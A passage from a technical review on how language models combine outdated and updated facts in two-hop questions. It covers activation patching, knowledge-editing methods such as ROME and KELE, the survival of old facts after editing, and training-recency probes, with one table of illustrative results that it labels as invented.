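The researcher then runs the model on "This is about Angela Merkel" and "This is about Olaf Scholz" and saves the vector at the last token of each name. These are the donor runs. During a run on "The spouse of the German chancellor is", one of these vectors replaces the vector at "chancellor". The researcher repeats this at each layer and measures

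D = logit("Britta") − logit("Joachim"),

using the first token of each name. A negative D favours Merkel's husband and a positive D favours Scholz's wife.

Here are some invented results for a model with 32 layers:

| Vector inserted at "chancellor" | D at layer 4 | D at layer 12 | D at layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Scholz, from "This is about Olaf Scholz" | −0.4 | 2.4 | −1.9 |
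| Scholz, from another undated prompt | −0.6 | 2.1 | −2.0 |
| Merkel, from "This is about Angela Merkel" | −2.3 | −3.1 | −2.0 |
| Pedro Sánchez, from an undated prompt | −1.5 | −0.8 | −2.0 |
| Pedro Sánchez, from a prompt dated 2023 | −1.4 | −0.7 | −2.0 |
| Random vector of the same length | −1.6 | −1.3 | −1.9 |

At layer 12, inserting Scholz raises D by 4.4, which is enough to change the preferred answer. Inserting an unrelated leader, Pedro Sánchez, the prime minister of Spain in 2023, raises D by 1.2, so 3.2 of the increase is specific to Scholz. Sánchez's vector removes whatever was at "chancellor" before, including anything that favoured "Joachim". Most of his effect may be disturbance, because a random vector raises D by 0.7.

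The logits of "Britta" and "Joachim" also need separate checks, because D would rise if the logit for "Joachim" fell while the one for "Britta" stayed the same. That wouldn't show that the model had looked up Scholz's wife. Such drops occurred in Yavuz's results, where copying neurons from the first-hop question typically raised the bridge entity's logit by 4.1 and lowered the correct answer's by 3.7, while setting a separately chosen group of neurons to zero mostly lowered the correct answer's logit. In the Sánchez control, the name of his wife, Begoña Gómez, should become more likely if the model can still do the second step.

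### Separating the person from the date

The main donor prompts name the person and give no date, because a vector from "In 2023, the German chancellor" could transfer the year instead of Scholz.

The two Sánchez rows show how much a date changes D without Scholz. In the invented results, adding 2023 to the donor prompt raises D by only 0.1, so a transferred date can't explain much of the Scholz effect. If D had risen to 2, the year alone would have been enough to select Scholz.

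Researchers would have to repeat this check for each model, because training affects how much a model relies on the year. *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026) describes patches on 115 dated questions whose answers differ between an earlier year and 2024. A model trained on text in chronological order processed the year but gave it much less weight than the comparison model did.

Even without a date, the Scholz vector can carry information about time, because his name is associated with the years when he was chancellor. Because he is well known, the vector may also contain facts about him, such as the name of his wife, Britta Ernst. As with probes, asking about several facts helps distinguish a representation of Scholz from a single prepared answer. If the same vector changes the spouse answer to Britta Ernst and the birthplace answer from Merkel's Hamburg to Scholz's Osnabrück, it more likely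 represents Scholz himself.

### Choosing the layer and position

Results from Llama 3 8B suggest which layers a swap should work at. Biran and colleagues found that, when the model answered correctly, the bridge entity first appeared at about layer 9 and the final answer at about layer 14. Yao and colleagues, using a version trained to follow instructions, found them at about layers 6 and 19. In Shi's tests of that version, inserting the bridge entity worked best up to layer 10, and the model had mostly stopped using it by layer 18. The invented table follows this pattern, with a large effect at layer 12 and almost none at layer 24.

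The model may choose the office-holder later than this when the question includes a date. For single-fact questions in Llama-2, *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) places the choice between holders in layers 16 to 19. In the 7-billion-parameter version, Biran and colleagues first found the final answer to two-hop questions at layer 16 on average. If the timing of the choice is the same in two-hop questions, the model might use the year to select Scholz only when it is already retrieving a spouse. This is only a hint, because the studies used different prompts and methods. A version swap on dated two-hop questions could test it.

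The right token position for the swap may differ between models, as it does for probes. Inserting Scholz at "chancellor" might change the answer even if the model normally selects a chancellor at the last token. Repeating the swap at the last token would cover this possibility, but only in layers before the answer appears there.

Researchers should choose the layer using a separate set of questions. Otherwise they face the same problem as in back-patching, where trying hundreds of combinations and reporting any success makes the effect look stronger than it is. Shi avoided this by using other chains to find the layers.

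### What the model did without the patch

If inserting Scholz reliably changes the answer to Britta Ernst, the model can combine Scholz with the fact about his wife. But the model may not have used Merkel when it originally answered "Joachim Sauer". That answer could have come from a shortcut that the inserted vector was strong enough to override.

To learn what the model did, researchers need to remove something from the original run and see whether the original answer becomes less likely. Shi ran such a test on unchanging facts, using questions that the models had answered correctly. Shi prevented all later positions from reading the vector at the end of the bridge description. Blocking this from the early layers onwards made the models get 40 to 48 per cent of these questions wrong.

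So more than half of the correct answers stayed correct. The models may have used shortcuts or found the bridge entity at another position. Biran and colleagues filtered out some shortcuts and found signs that important information moved from the description to the end of the prompt in 78 to 97 per cent of correct cases. But they counted a case if any of three methods detected this, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

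For a changing fact, blocking the whole vector at "chancellor" would remove too much, because a shortcut from "German chancellor" to Joachim Sauer also depends on that word. The answer could change whether or not the model had used Merkel. Researchers need to remove what distinguishes Merkel from Scholz while keeping the information about Germany and the office.

One way is to average vectors from many undated descriptions of Merkel and do the same for Scholz. Let u be the direction from Scholz's average to Merkel's, scaled to length 1, and let m be the midpoint between them. The changed vector is

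h′ = h − [u·(h − m)]u.

This makes the vector neutral between the two chancellors along u and leaves everything else unchanged. In the invented example, suppose this lowers the lead of "Joachim" over "Britta" from 2.0 to 0.7, while removing the difference between two Spanish prime ministers lowers it only to 1.9. That would be evidence that the model's own answer depended on Merkel, because nothing has been added to favour Scholz.

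Removing Merkel's average vector should also make "Hamburg" less likely when the question asks where the chancellor was born. The vector could contain her husband's name as well as her identity, so removing it might also weaken a shortcut to "Joachim". It is less likely to weaken all three of the separate shortcuts to her husband, her birthplace and her university.

The table gives the expected results of both tests. The mixed-version row uses the Dynabook chain, where Toshiba's present head office is in Kawasaki and Sharp's is in Osaka:

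| What the model did | Original answer | After inserting the other holder | After removing the difference between the holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated chain | Joachim Sauer | Scholz moves the answer towards Britta Ernst | Sauer's lead over Ernst falls |
| Updated chain | Britta Ernst | Merkel moves the answer towards Joachim Sauer | Ernst's lead over Sauer falls |
| Mixed-version chain | Kawasaki | Sharp moves the answer towards Osaka | Kawasaki's lead over Osaka falls |
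| Shortcut | Sauer or Ernst | The answer may still move | The lead changes little |
| Parallel routes | Sauer or Ernst | The answer moves, perhaps only partly | The lead falls partly, or hardly at all if another route compensates |

An outdated chain and a shortcut to Joachim Sauer can look identical after an insertion. Only the removal test gives different predictions for them.

In the mixed-version case, the answer after the swap also shows which period the second fact came from. If inserting Sharp gives Osaka, the model has probably kept using present-day headquarters. If it gives Sakai, where Sharp had its headquarters in 2017, changing the owner has also changed the period of the second fact. This could be because the name "Sharp" is associated with a particular time in the training data.

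Parallel routes are the hardest to identify. Shalev, Feder and Goldstein (2024), in *Distributional reasoning in LLMs*, describe multi-hop reasoning as a set of parallel processes and model it as a linear transformation. A model that works this way might have both Merkel and Scholz partly active at "chancellor" and add up their effects on the answer. It wouldn't choose one version before looking up the spouse, so there would be no single version that it used.

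### Backup routes

A model can also switch to another route when a researcher disables the first. Yavuz cites work by McGrath and colleagues on the "Hydra effect", in which later layers compensate for disabled ones. If removing the model's representation of Merkel leaves the answer "Joachim Sauer" unchanged, the model might never have used that representation, or it might have switched to a shortcut after the removal.

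Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons and found that as few as one to eight neurons were enough to change the model's preferred answer. In 17 of the 28 chains where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. This was more common when the model had only a small preference for its original answer, although Yavuz chose the cutoff for a small preference after seeing some of the data.

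These are alternative ways to change an answer, but they don't prove that the model has spare routes for producing it. They do mean that a successful patch doesn't show that its neurons are the only ones involved. To test which version the model uses, researchers could remove the difference between Merkel and Scholz at several layers and positions at once. If "Joachim" still kept its full lead, that would strengthen the case for a shortcut. They should also report the original lead, since an effect of the same size can reverse a small lead but not a large one.

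The comparison needs vectors with similar content, not just random ones. In a separate test on capital cities, Yavuz set 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero and the correct answer's lead fell by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the 12 neurons' values with values from questions about other capitals also changed almost nothing, so the model needed roughly their usual values, whatever the question was. The comparison with random neurons alone would have wrongly suggested that the 12 neurons contained information about the answer. The removal test uses Spanish prime ministers to avoid the same mistake.

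### Misleading directions

Changing only one direction in a vector is more precise than replacing the whole vector, but it can create an effect that doesn't occur in the normal model. Suppose a vector has two numbers. The first is −2 for Merkel and 2 for Scholz, but later layers don't use it. The second is always 0 in normal use, although later layers would raise the logit of "Britta" if it became positive.

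Replacing Merkel's whole vector, (−2, 0), with Scholz's, (2, 0), has no effect on the answer. But a researcher could instead patch only the diagonal direction, in which both numbers increase equally. The difference between the two vectors is (4, 0), and its component along the diagonal is (2, 2), so the patched vector is (0, 2). "Britta" then becomes more likely because the patch has changed the second number, which the model normally leaves at 0. The researcher could wrongly conclude that the model stores the chancellor along the diagonal and uses it to find the spouse.

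Makelov, Lange and Nanda called this an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion was too broad, because it would also include some intuitively correct explanations. They also argued that the illusions found in practice came from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their patches.

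The disagreement matters less for the removal test than for methods that search for whichever direction changes the answer most. In the example, such a search could find the diagonal. The removal test uses the difference between the average Merkel and Scholz vectors. These averages differ only in the first number, so removing that direction would correctly have no effect.

Researchers who patch a single direction should compare the result with swapping the whole vector at the same layer and position. If swapping in the whole vector for Scholz doesn't change the answer, but changing one direction produces "Britta Ernst", the model probably doesn't normally use that direction to find the chancellor's spouse.

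## What edited models show about old facts in new chains

Inserting Scholz or removing Merkel affects only a single run of the model, whereas a knowledge edit changes the weights, so its effect lasts and the researcher can ask the edited model any number of questions. With an edit, the researcher also knows which versions of the fact the model has stored and which came first, which is hard to establish for facts learned from ordinary text. The researcher can check that the model knows the old fact, choose the new one, make the edit, and compare the answers before and after.

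Most of these studies use the invented changes in MQuAKE. In one question, the model must name the capital of the country where Lou Pearlman, an American music manager, held citizenship. Two edits make Pearlman an Indian citizen and move India's capital to Taloga, a small town in Oklahoma, which changes the answer from Washington to Taloga. Hardly any document will mention Pearlman and Taloga together, so a model that answers "Taloga" has almost certainly combined the two edits.

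"Washington" is weaker evidence because it could come from the outdated chain or from a memorised link that bypasses Pearlman's citizenship. "New Delhi" would mean that the model used the first edit and ignored the second, much like a mixed-version chain, but the usual scoring treats it the same as any other wrong answer.

### How an edit changes a weight matrix

Many of the studies use ROME (rank-one model editing), which Meng and colleagues published in 2022, or a method derived from it. These are locate-then-edit methods, which first find the layers where a fact seems to be stored and then change the weights there. ROME treats one weight matrix in an MLP, W, as a lookup table. The MLP turns the vector at the last token of the subject's name into a key, k\*, and W turns that key into a value, Wk\*, which the layer adds to the residual stream. ROME searches for a value v\* that makes the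 model give the new answer, then replaces W with

W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Here C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary Wikipedia text. Multiplying W′ by k\* gives exactly v\*. For any other key k, the result is

W′k = Wk + s(v\* − Wk\*), where s = (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The edit therefore adds the same vector for every key, scaled by a number s that is 1 for the edited subject and should be near 0 for unrelated subjects.

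In a chain, the edit therefore has its full effect only where the model forms a key close to k\*, which normally means where the prompt names the subject. Other routes to the old answer may also survive, because the old matrix W is still part of W′ and the other layers are unchanged.

### Measuring what remains of the old fact

Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Multi-hop Reasoning through Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Model Editing*, argue that these remains cause edited models to revert to old answers. They illustrate this with an edit that changes the US president from Barack Obama to Joe Biden. Asked for the president's wife, the edited model might still recall Obama and answer "Michelle". The experiments instead use 3,000 sets of invented changes from MQuAKE, and some of the prompts include the question about the president's spouse as a worked example, with the answer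 "Jill Biden".

They measure how much of an old fact remains with a Retain Score:

Retain Score = (D_o − μ) / σ

D_o is the old answer's logit when the model completes the single-fact prompt, such as "The president of the USA is". μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logits for the whole vocabulary. A score of 8 means the old answer's logit is eight standard deviations above the mean, but the score doesn't show whether that logit is higher than the new answer's.

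Zhang, Fang and colleagues used ROME to edit GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021. Scores were often between 10 and 15 before the edits and between 5 and 10 afterwards. When a question involved several edits, the researchers added up the scores. The model gave more original answers and fewer updated ones to questions with higher totals.

That pattern fits their explanation, but the number of edits could also produce it, since a question with four edits will usually have a higher total than one with a single edit. *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) breaks down GPT-J's results on the same question set by number of edits. With written reasoning, the ROME-edited model gave the updated answer to 23.8 per cent of questions with one edit and 2.6 per cent of those with four. Before editing, GPT-J gave the original answer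 more often on the four-edit questions (48.5 per cent) than on the one-edit questions (37.0 per cent). Both trends would therefore appear even if the remains of the old facts had no effect.

Better evidence comes from reducing those remains on purpose. Zhang, Fang and colleagues did this with KELE, a version of ROME that also pushes down the old answer's logit while searching for v\*. The table gives GPT-J's results as percentages of questions:

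| Model | Updated answer, no written steps | Original answer, no written steps | Updated answer, written steps | Original answer, written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 2.9 | 28.2 | 8.9 | 55.5 |
| Edited with ROME | 7.5 | 12.9 | 27.5 | 28.7 |
| Edited with KELE | 13.6 | 9.2 | 43.2 | 19.5 |

KELE did better than ROME on every measure, but erasure may not be the only reason, because KELE edited layer 12, while ROME usually edits layer 5 in GPT-J. A fairer test kept the layer fixed and made the erasure progressively stronger. This steadily reduced the original answers, as the explanation predicts. The updated answers peaked at a mild setting and then levelled off or fell, so removing the old fact did not by itself make the model use the new one.

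In the columns without written steps, which are the relevant ones for latent chaining, ROME reduced the share of original answers by about 15 percentage points but raised the share of updated answers by less than 5. Roughly 80 per cent of the edited model's answers matched neither the original nor the updated chain. Reversion to the original answer is common, but it is not the most common failure on these questions.

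### Why the position of the edited fact matters

Zhang, Li and colleagues give a different explanation, based on where a model looks up each fact. They applied GPT-J's final step to vectors from earlier layers, at the last token of two-hop prompts. The bridge entity was most visible in layers 15 to 17, and the final answer in layers 21 to 24. When the prompt named the subject directly, the subject showed no such peak before the answer appeared.

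They then weakened the bridge entity's signal at the last token. Doing this in layers 17 to 19 made the final answer less likely, while weakening an unrelated word's signal had almost no effect. The same test on the MLPs' outputs had its main effect in layers 17 to 21. So in a two-hop question, GPT-J seems to look up the second fact in later layers, at the last token of the prompt. Standard edits change early layers, using prompts that name the subject.

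Suppose an edit changes Spain's capital from Madrid to Hartford in a model. The prompt "The mayor of the capital city of Spain is" names Spain, so the edit can take effect in the edited layers. With the prompt "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is", the model first has to work out that the country is Spain. It does this only after the edited layers, so it answers "Madrid".

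Zhang, Li and colleagues tested this by applying PMET, a related method, to layers 3 to 8. The edited model answered 64.3 per cent of questions correctly when the edited fact came first in the chain and 2.9 per cent when it came second. With fill-in-the-blank prompts, the figures were 43.4 and 4.6 per cent.

The IFMET method adds a second edit in layers 16 to 20, using two-hop prompts. On a smaller set of questions, it raised accuracy from 15.9 to 28.4 per cent. Using two-hop prompts to edit the early layers gave 15.1 per cent, and editing the later layers with ordinary single-fact prompts gave 17.7 per cent. The gain therefore depended on both the later layers and the two-hop prompts.

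He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, found the same contrast with ROME. They also used GPT-J and gave it examples with immediate answers to discourage written reasoning. The figures are percentages:

| Edited layer | First fact edited: recalls the edit | First fact edited: two-hop correct | Second fact edited: recalls the edit | Second fact edited: two-hop correct |
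|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5 | 28.3 | 79.7 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 89.6 | 22.5 | 72.1 | 6.7 |
| 15 | 72.5 | 14.2 | 52.6 | 8.9 |
| 20 | 31.7 | 3.3 | 28.1 | 10.0 |
| Six layers from 5 to 20 | 97.5 | 23.3 | 91.6 | 39.8 |

Editing later layers helped with the second fact, even though the model recalled those edits less reliably when a question was reworded. He and colleagues attribute this unreliability to the subject's key, which changes more in later layers when the prompt is reworded. The average cosine similarity between the keys for the original and reworded prompts falls from about 0.80 at layer 5 to 0.50 at layer 25. Editing six layers at once largely solved the problem for second facts, but it also damaged the model. Its score on a separate test of whether edits leave similar facts unchanged fell from 76 to 17 per cent.

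The deeper-layer explanation doesn't account for reversion in the president's spouse question, because the changing fact comes first in that chain. In Zhang, Li and colleagues' larger test, the PMET-edited model still gave the original answer to 23.6 per cent of questions where the edits started with the first fact, compared with 38.4 per cent before editing. Many of these answers must have a cause other than unedited later layers.

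The explanation is more useful for chains where both facts change. Suppose a researcher edits a model so that Sharp owns Dynabook and has its headquarters in Osaka instead of Sakai. If GPT-J's pattern holds, a model asked where Dynabook's owner is based will often use the new owner but the old headquarters, and answer "Sakai". The result would be a mixed-version chain, even though each edit works when tested alone.

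### When the new fact blocks the answer

He and colleagues also describe models answering with the new bridge entity, an error that looks like a failed update but isn't reversion. In their example, an edit changes the world's tallest building from the Burj Khalifa to the Eiffel Tower, and the question asks which country the tallest building is in. The updated answer is "France", reversion would give "United Arab Emirates", and this error would give "Eiffel Tower".

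To count these cases, they deleted the first fact's answer (the bridge entity) from the model's predictions and checked whether the correct final answer then ranked first. After a layer-5 edit, this raised the number of correct answers from 85 to 121, so the bridge entity had blocked 29.8 per cent of the correct answers the model could otherwise have given. In the unedited model, the number rose only from 121 to 125, a blocked share of 3.2 per cent. With six edited layers, the blocked share reached 55.8 per cent.

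The totals of 121 and 125 are close, which suggests that an edit at layer 5 did little harm to the second step. The edited model often had the right country available but named the building instead. An answer of "Eiffel Tower" is evidence that the model used the updated version of the fact, because it has clearly retrieved the new building. Scoring that answer only as an error understates the new version's influence.

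After the edit, the original answer was still among the ten most likely tokens in 46 per cent of cases. This figure may overstate how often the old fact survived, because a common answer such as "United States" could be in the top ten for many questions about citizenship, whatever the model had learned about the person. He and colleagues suggest that ROME leaves the old association in place and adds a stronger signal that competes with it. This would explain both kinds of error. A strong new signal can displace the final answer, and the old fact can return wherever the new signal is weak.

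### Suppressed facts

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, tested whether old facts survive an edit. They looked for positions in the edited weight matrix that they could set to zero to undo an edit, and they used the same positions for every fact. A fixed list of positions can't contain the information that Marie Curie discovered radium, so if setting them to zero brings back "radium" after an edit to "krypton", the model must still have stored it.

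They trained this mask on 3,000 edits and tested it on 1,700 others, using ROME and MEMIT, a related method for making many edits at once. The three models had between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. After the edits, the original answer was more likely than the new one in at most 7.2 per cent of the training cases. When the mask set 4.5 to 15.3 per cent of the weights in the edited matrix to zero, the original answer was more likely than the new one in 68 to 82 per cent of the unseen edits. The model's top prediction matched the unedited model's in 60 to 78 per cent of the unseen edits.

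ROME's formula adds a term to W without removing anything, which makes it less surprising that these facts survived. The experiment shows that the model can return to the old answer without anyone knowing which fact the edit changed. It doesn't show whether the old fact is in what remains of W, in other layers, or in both.

Holmov and colleagues also studied how the edits override the old fact. In GPT-2 XL, ROME made the edited layer's contribution to the answer's logit about 35 times as large as usual, and attention in later layers then added much more to the new answer. Later MLPs behaved much as they had before the edit. The mask removed the extra attention, and keeping the mask in place during editing reduced ROME's success rate from 98 to 38 per cent. The researchers conclude that edits suppress the old fact by drawing attention to the new one.

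They say this explains why edits fail to spread to related facts, but they tested only single facts, so for two-hop questions it is still only a plausible inference. If the model attends less to the edited signal in a two-hop question than in a direct one, it could use the old president in the chain even though it names the new one when asked directly.

### Putting the new fact in the prompt as well

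An old fact can also influence a chain when the model has been given the new one. Zhao and Wu (2026), in *TASK Memory*, gave Qwen3-8B a written note of each changed fact and asked it 600 multi-step questions from MQuAKE. With the note alone, the model answered 69.0 per cent correctly and gave the original answer to 6.5 per cent (39 questions). When they combined the note with a weight edit and a vector that steers the model towards using the note, accuracy rose to 76.5 per cent and original answers fell to 3.0 per cent (18 questions).

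Nearly all of the improvement came from the edit. With the note and the edit but no steering vector, the model gave the correct answer 76.8 per cent of the time and the original answer 3.2 per cent of the time. So even a model that can read the new fact seems to benefit when an edit weakens the old one in its weights.

The edit did much less on its own. It cut original answers from 27.5 to 14.3 per cent but raised correct answers only from 2.8 to 5.5 per cent. ROME had a similar effect in GPT-J, which is about four years older than Qwen3-8B. A fall in original answers therefore doesn't prove that a model has started to use the updated chain.

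### Real changes that models already know

Invented changes, such as moving India's capital to Taloga, make it easy to tell when an edit has worked, but they are unrealistic. MQuAKE-T, a part of MQuAKE, uses real changes instead, such as a new head of government. Researchers replace the outdated fact with the current one, then ask questions that depend on the new fact. This test seems ideal for questions about the president's spouse, as long as the model doesn't know about the change before the edit.

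In *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested two models from 2024 on MQuAKE-T's two-hop questions. Before any editing, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the updated answer to 60.8 per cent of the questions and Llama 3.1 8B to 52.3 per cent. On questions about invented changes, both scored 1.5 per cent. Li and colleagues infer that the models had already learned many of the "new" facts from their training data.

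The table shows the percentage of updated answers on the two-hop questions after different kinds of edit:

| Editing method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3 | 60.8 |
| EMMET | 52.8 | 70.3 |
| MEMIT | 53.3 | 70.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 54.8 | 44.3 |
| WISE | 67.8 | 55.8 |
| AdaLoRA | 84.0 | 76.3 |
| CODE (Li and colleagues' method) | 85.3 | 79.3 |

After editing with MEMIT, Llama gave the updated answer in more than half of the chains, but this was only one percentage point above the baseline in the first row. Qwen gave fewer updated answers after editing with AlphaEdit or WISE than it had before.

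These scores are also weak evidence about latent chaining. Li and colleagues told the models to think step by step, and they counted a question as correct if the model got any one of three wordings right. The unedited models would probably score lower if they had to answer immediately and saw only one wording, but their training data would still contain some of the facts.

Contamination also undermines the main advantage of editing. If a model already stores both versions of a fact, researchers can't tell which it learned first or whether an updated answer comes from the edit. They can avoid this by choosing the changes separately for each model and keeping only those where the unedited model gives the outdated fact and doesn't give the new one, even when the question includes a date.

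The "updated" office-holder may have since left office, as with François Hollande in Hossain and colleagues' data. One of Li and colleagues' examples replaces Nicola Sturgeon with Humza Yousaf as head of the Scottish government, but John Swinney took over in May 2024, so the correct answer, Swinney, would count as wrong.

If a model knows both Sturgeon and Yousaf, researchers can still use the contaminated questions, without any editing, to calculate a success rate for each version of the fact.

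### Keeping both versions

All of the edits so far aim to replace the old fact, which isn't really what a user would want when a fact changes over time. Barack Obama was president in 2015, so even after an edit that makes Biden the president, the answer to "Who was the US president's spouse in 2015?" should still be Michelle Obama.

ROME's formula shows why it is difficult to keep both presidents. Each key can have only one value, so the date has to change the key. In "The president of the USA in 2015 is", the date comes too late to affect the key at "USA". Putting the date first allows different keys, but only if the model has carried information about the year to "USA" by the edited layer.

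Two versions of a fact have almost identical keys. If the keys differ by only a hundredth of their length, the weight matrix has to magnify that difference enormously to produce two different answers. Zhao and Wu ran into this problem when they inserted 100 facts, revised 50 of them, and tried to fit all the versions into one weight change. The model then gave the current value in 1.3 per cent of cases and an old one in 3.3 per cent, and it got every unrelated question wrong that it had previously answered correctly. The model had broken down, so the result doesn't show which version it preferred.

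They solved this by giving each version its own removable weight change and loading only the latest. With this and the written notes, the model gave the current answer 99.0 per cent of the time and never gave an old one. But because the old version isn't loaded, the model doesn't have a second, dated fact to choose from.

METO, a method that Yin and colleagues published in 2024, goes further towards keeping both the old fact and the new one. According to Zhang, Li and colleagues, it edits both facts and also trains the model's predictions about time, so that the model loses less of its historical knowledge.

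Dated two-hop questions would show whether such an edit carries over to chains. If it does, the model should answer "Michelle Obama" for 2015 and "Jill Biden" for 2023, while a model with an overwritten fact should tend to answer "Jill Biden" for both. When the question is undated, the answer "Michelle Obama" after overwriting suggests that the edit was incomplete. If the model is supposed to keep both presidents, the same answer may only mean that it chose the wrong period.

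### How far an edit resembles learning from text

Models give edited facts a much higher probability than most facts they learn from text. In Holmov and colleagues' tests, unedited GPT-2 XL gave the original answers an average probability of 4.5 per cent, while after editing with ROME it gave the new answers an average of 87 per cent. In Llama 3.2 3B, the increase was about eightfold, from a far lower starting level. Ordinary learning probably doesn't make a new president so dominant, so editing may be largely responsible for the error in which the new bridge entity blocks the final answer.

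Invented facts also contradict much of what the model learned in training. Li and colleagues measured how often an edited model's output gives the new fact, then contradicts it and doesn't return to it. One answer gave Australia as the birthplace of cricket, as the edit required, then corrected this to England. Replies from unedited Qwen 2.5 7B also contradicted themselves, in up to 95.6 per cent of cases, when Li and colleagues made them begin with the invented answer. Adding a made-up news story that explained the change reduced this to 6.6 per cent.

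Real changes usually come with such explanations, because election reports name both the loser and the winner. Li and colleagues tested five existing methods on two-hop questions. In Llama, the rate of self-contradiction was 19 to 47 per cent for invented changes and 4 to 16 per cent for real ones. In Qwen, it was 26 to 75 per cent for invented changes and 9 to 34 per cent for real ones. Some of that difference must be due to contamination, since a model is less likely to contradict a fact it has already learned. Still, reversion rates from invented edits are probably too high to use as estimates for real changes.

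The two ways of updating also affect shortcuts differently. An edit to the president doesn't change any direct link from the White House to Michelle Obama, while news text about a new president often names the new First Lady too. Ju and colleagues, cited by Zhang, Fang and colleagues, found that such shortcuts contribute to edited models' failures on multi-step questions. Some answers that look like reversion may therefore come from a shortcut, without the model recalling the old president.

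CaKE, the method Yao and colleagues used to swap France and China, narrows this gap by training the model on questions that use the new fact in a chain. Further training on ordinary text would be even closer to how a model normally learns about a new president, because it can change the president, the spouse and the direct link between the office and the spouse together.

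## What retraining on the new fact shows

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on new text. It adjusts weights throughout the network instead of targeting one stored fact, and it does not ensure that earlier knowledge is erased. After fine-tuning on articles about a new chancellor, a model may still store the old chancellor's name along with the new one.

### Two biographies of the same person

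Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, created contradictions of this kind on purpose. They used GPT-4o to write short biographies of 2,000 fictional people. Half had two biographies, identical except for the university or the employer, and the other half had one. The universities and employers had random words for names, so no model could already have facts about them.

The researchers trained four models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on the whole set. They then trained a second copy of each model on the same set without the second biography of each pair, so these copies learned only the first university, with no conflicting second one.

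To locate the conflict, Pham and colleagues applied the model's final step to each layer's vector at the end of prompts such as "Niels Cavalli studies at University of" and measured how uncertain the resulting prediction was. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, uncertainty fell at the same rate in both twins until layer 40. After that, it kept falling in the conflict-free twin but rose in the conflicted one. The other three models behaved similarly, and Pham and colleagues conclude that conflicts arise and get resolved in the last few layers.

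As with a probe that finds nothing, though, this doesn't show that the two universities were absent from earlier layers.

They then patched between the twins. They took cases where the conflicted model gave the second university, copied in attention outputs from the conflict-free twin, and counted how often the answer changed to the first university. They also tried this on DynamicQA, where they made conflicts by replacing the fact in a passage about a real subject with an alternative. The figures are percentages of answers changed:

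| Model | Fictional people, best layer | Fictional people, 30 heads | Real subjects, best layer | Real subjects, 30 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 21.4 | 68.1 | 14.1 | 47.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 61.9 | 80.5 | 42.5 | 52.6 |
| OPT-2.7B | 66.5 | 97.8 | 30.3 | 61.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.6 | 92.1 | 27.4 | 35.4 |

The best layer to patch was always near the end of the network. Patching 30 heads chosen separately for each question worked better than patching a whole layer. Both methods worked less well on real subjects. Pham and colleagues suggest this is because the original training data already contained the competing answers in uncontrolled amounts.

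The objection to Hossain and colleagues' patches also applies here, because the conflict-free twin can output only one university and its late attention outputs probably encode that university's name.

Pham and colleagues also investigated what determines which of the two facts the conflicted model gives. They looked for heads that mattered in at least half of the questions, which a general conflict-resolving mechanism should contain. Patching those heads changed only 5 to 52 per cent of answers about fictional people and 3 to 29 per cent of those about real subjects. They think it more likely that separate circuits retrieve the two facts and the stronger signal determines the answer, although their search was too coarse to rule out a shared mechanism. If they are right, a date cue strengthens one of two competing signals rather than switching the model between versions.

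If the model selected a university only in its last layers, the selection would come too late for a two-hop question, as with date cues. The model could then use one university to answer that question but give the other when asked directly. Pham and colleagues couldn't have observed this, because their invented universities had no known cities, and they trained on both biographies together, so neither university was the older version. The same design could test for it using real employers and their headquarters. The twins would also be good donors for a version swap, because both can run on exactly the same prompt, so a date or change of wording couldn't explain the result.

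### Recent in training and recent in the world

A model trained on two versions of a fact, one after the other, might keep some trace of which came last. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) found such a trace. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on six sets of questions and answers in a known order. The sets covered 16,000 famous people, each in only one set. Random strings replaced the people's names so that the model couldn't draw on earlier knowledge.

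After the model had trained on all six sets of people, the averages of its vectors for the people in each set lay in training order along one direction. A linear probe could tell people in the first set from people in the last with about 90 per cent accuracy, even for people not used to train the probe.

The direction mostly tracks the latest exposure rather than the first. When the researchers trained the model on one of the earlier sets again, that set moved to the "most recent" end. Fifteen passes over a set also moved it further toward that end than the usual five did. The trace persisted through 30 more passes over all six sets mixed together, after which the probe was still right about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

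The fact a model was trained on most recently may not be the current one. Angela Merkel published her memoirs in November 2024, when Olaf Scholz was chancellor. A model trained on news about Scholz and then on reviews of the book would have been trained on Merkel more recently, although she had left office three years earlier. Developers also usually shuffle training text, so an article from 2012 can come after one from 2024. Recency in training and recency in the world coincide only if the text arrives in date order, as it did for the chronologically trained model in *Specialists Learn Faster*.

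Detecting when a person appeared in training is different from detecting when a particular fact about them did. Krasheninnikov and colleagues ran a variant in which every person appeared in both of two training stages, but with different questions in each. This is closer to a changing fact, where Germany is the subject in both periods and only the chancellor differs. The probe correctly identified which stage had contained a given question only about 60 per cent of the time, and this signal disappeared completely after mixed training.

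A model can learn to use the trace. After fine-tuning to say which of two stages a name came from, it answered correctly for 80 per cent of new names. But Krasheninnikov and colleagues say they can't claim that models ordinarily use the trace. None of their facts conflicted, so the model never had to choose between an early and a late answer. A direct test would be to train a model on two successive holders of an office, move the vector along the recency direction, and check whether the answer changes from one holder to the other.

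### New facts that don't combine

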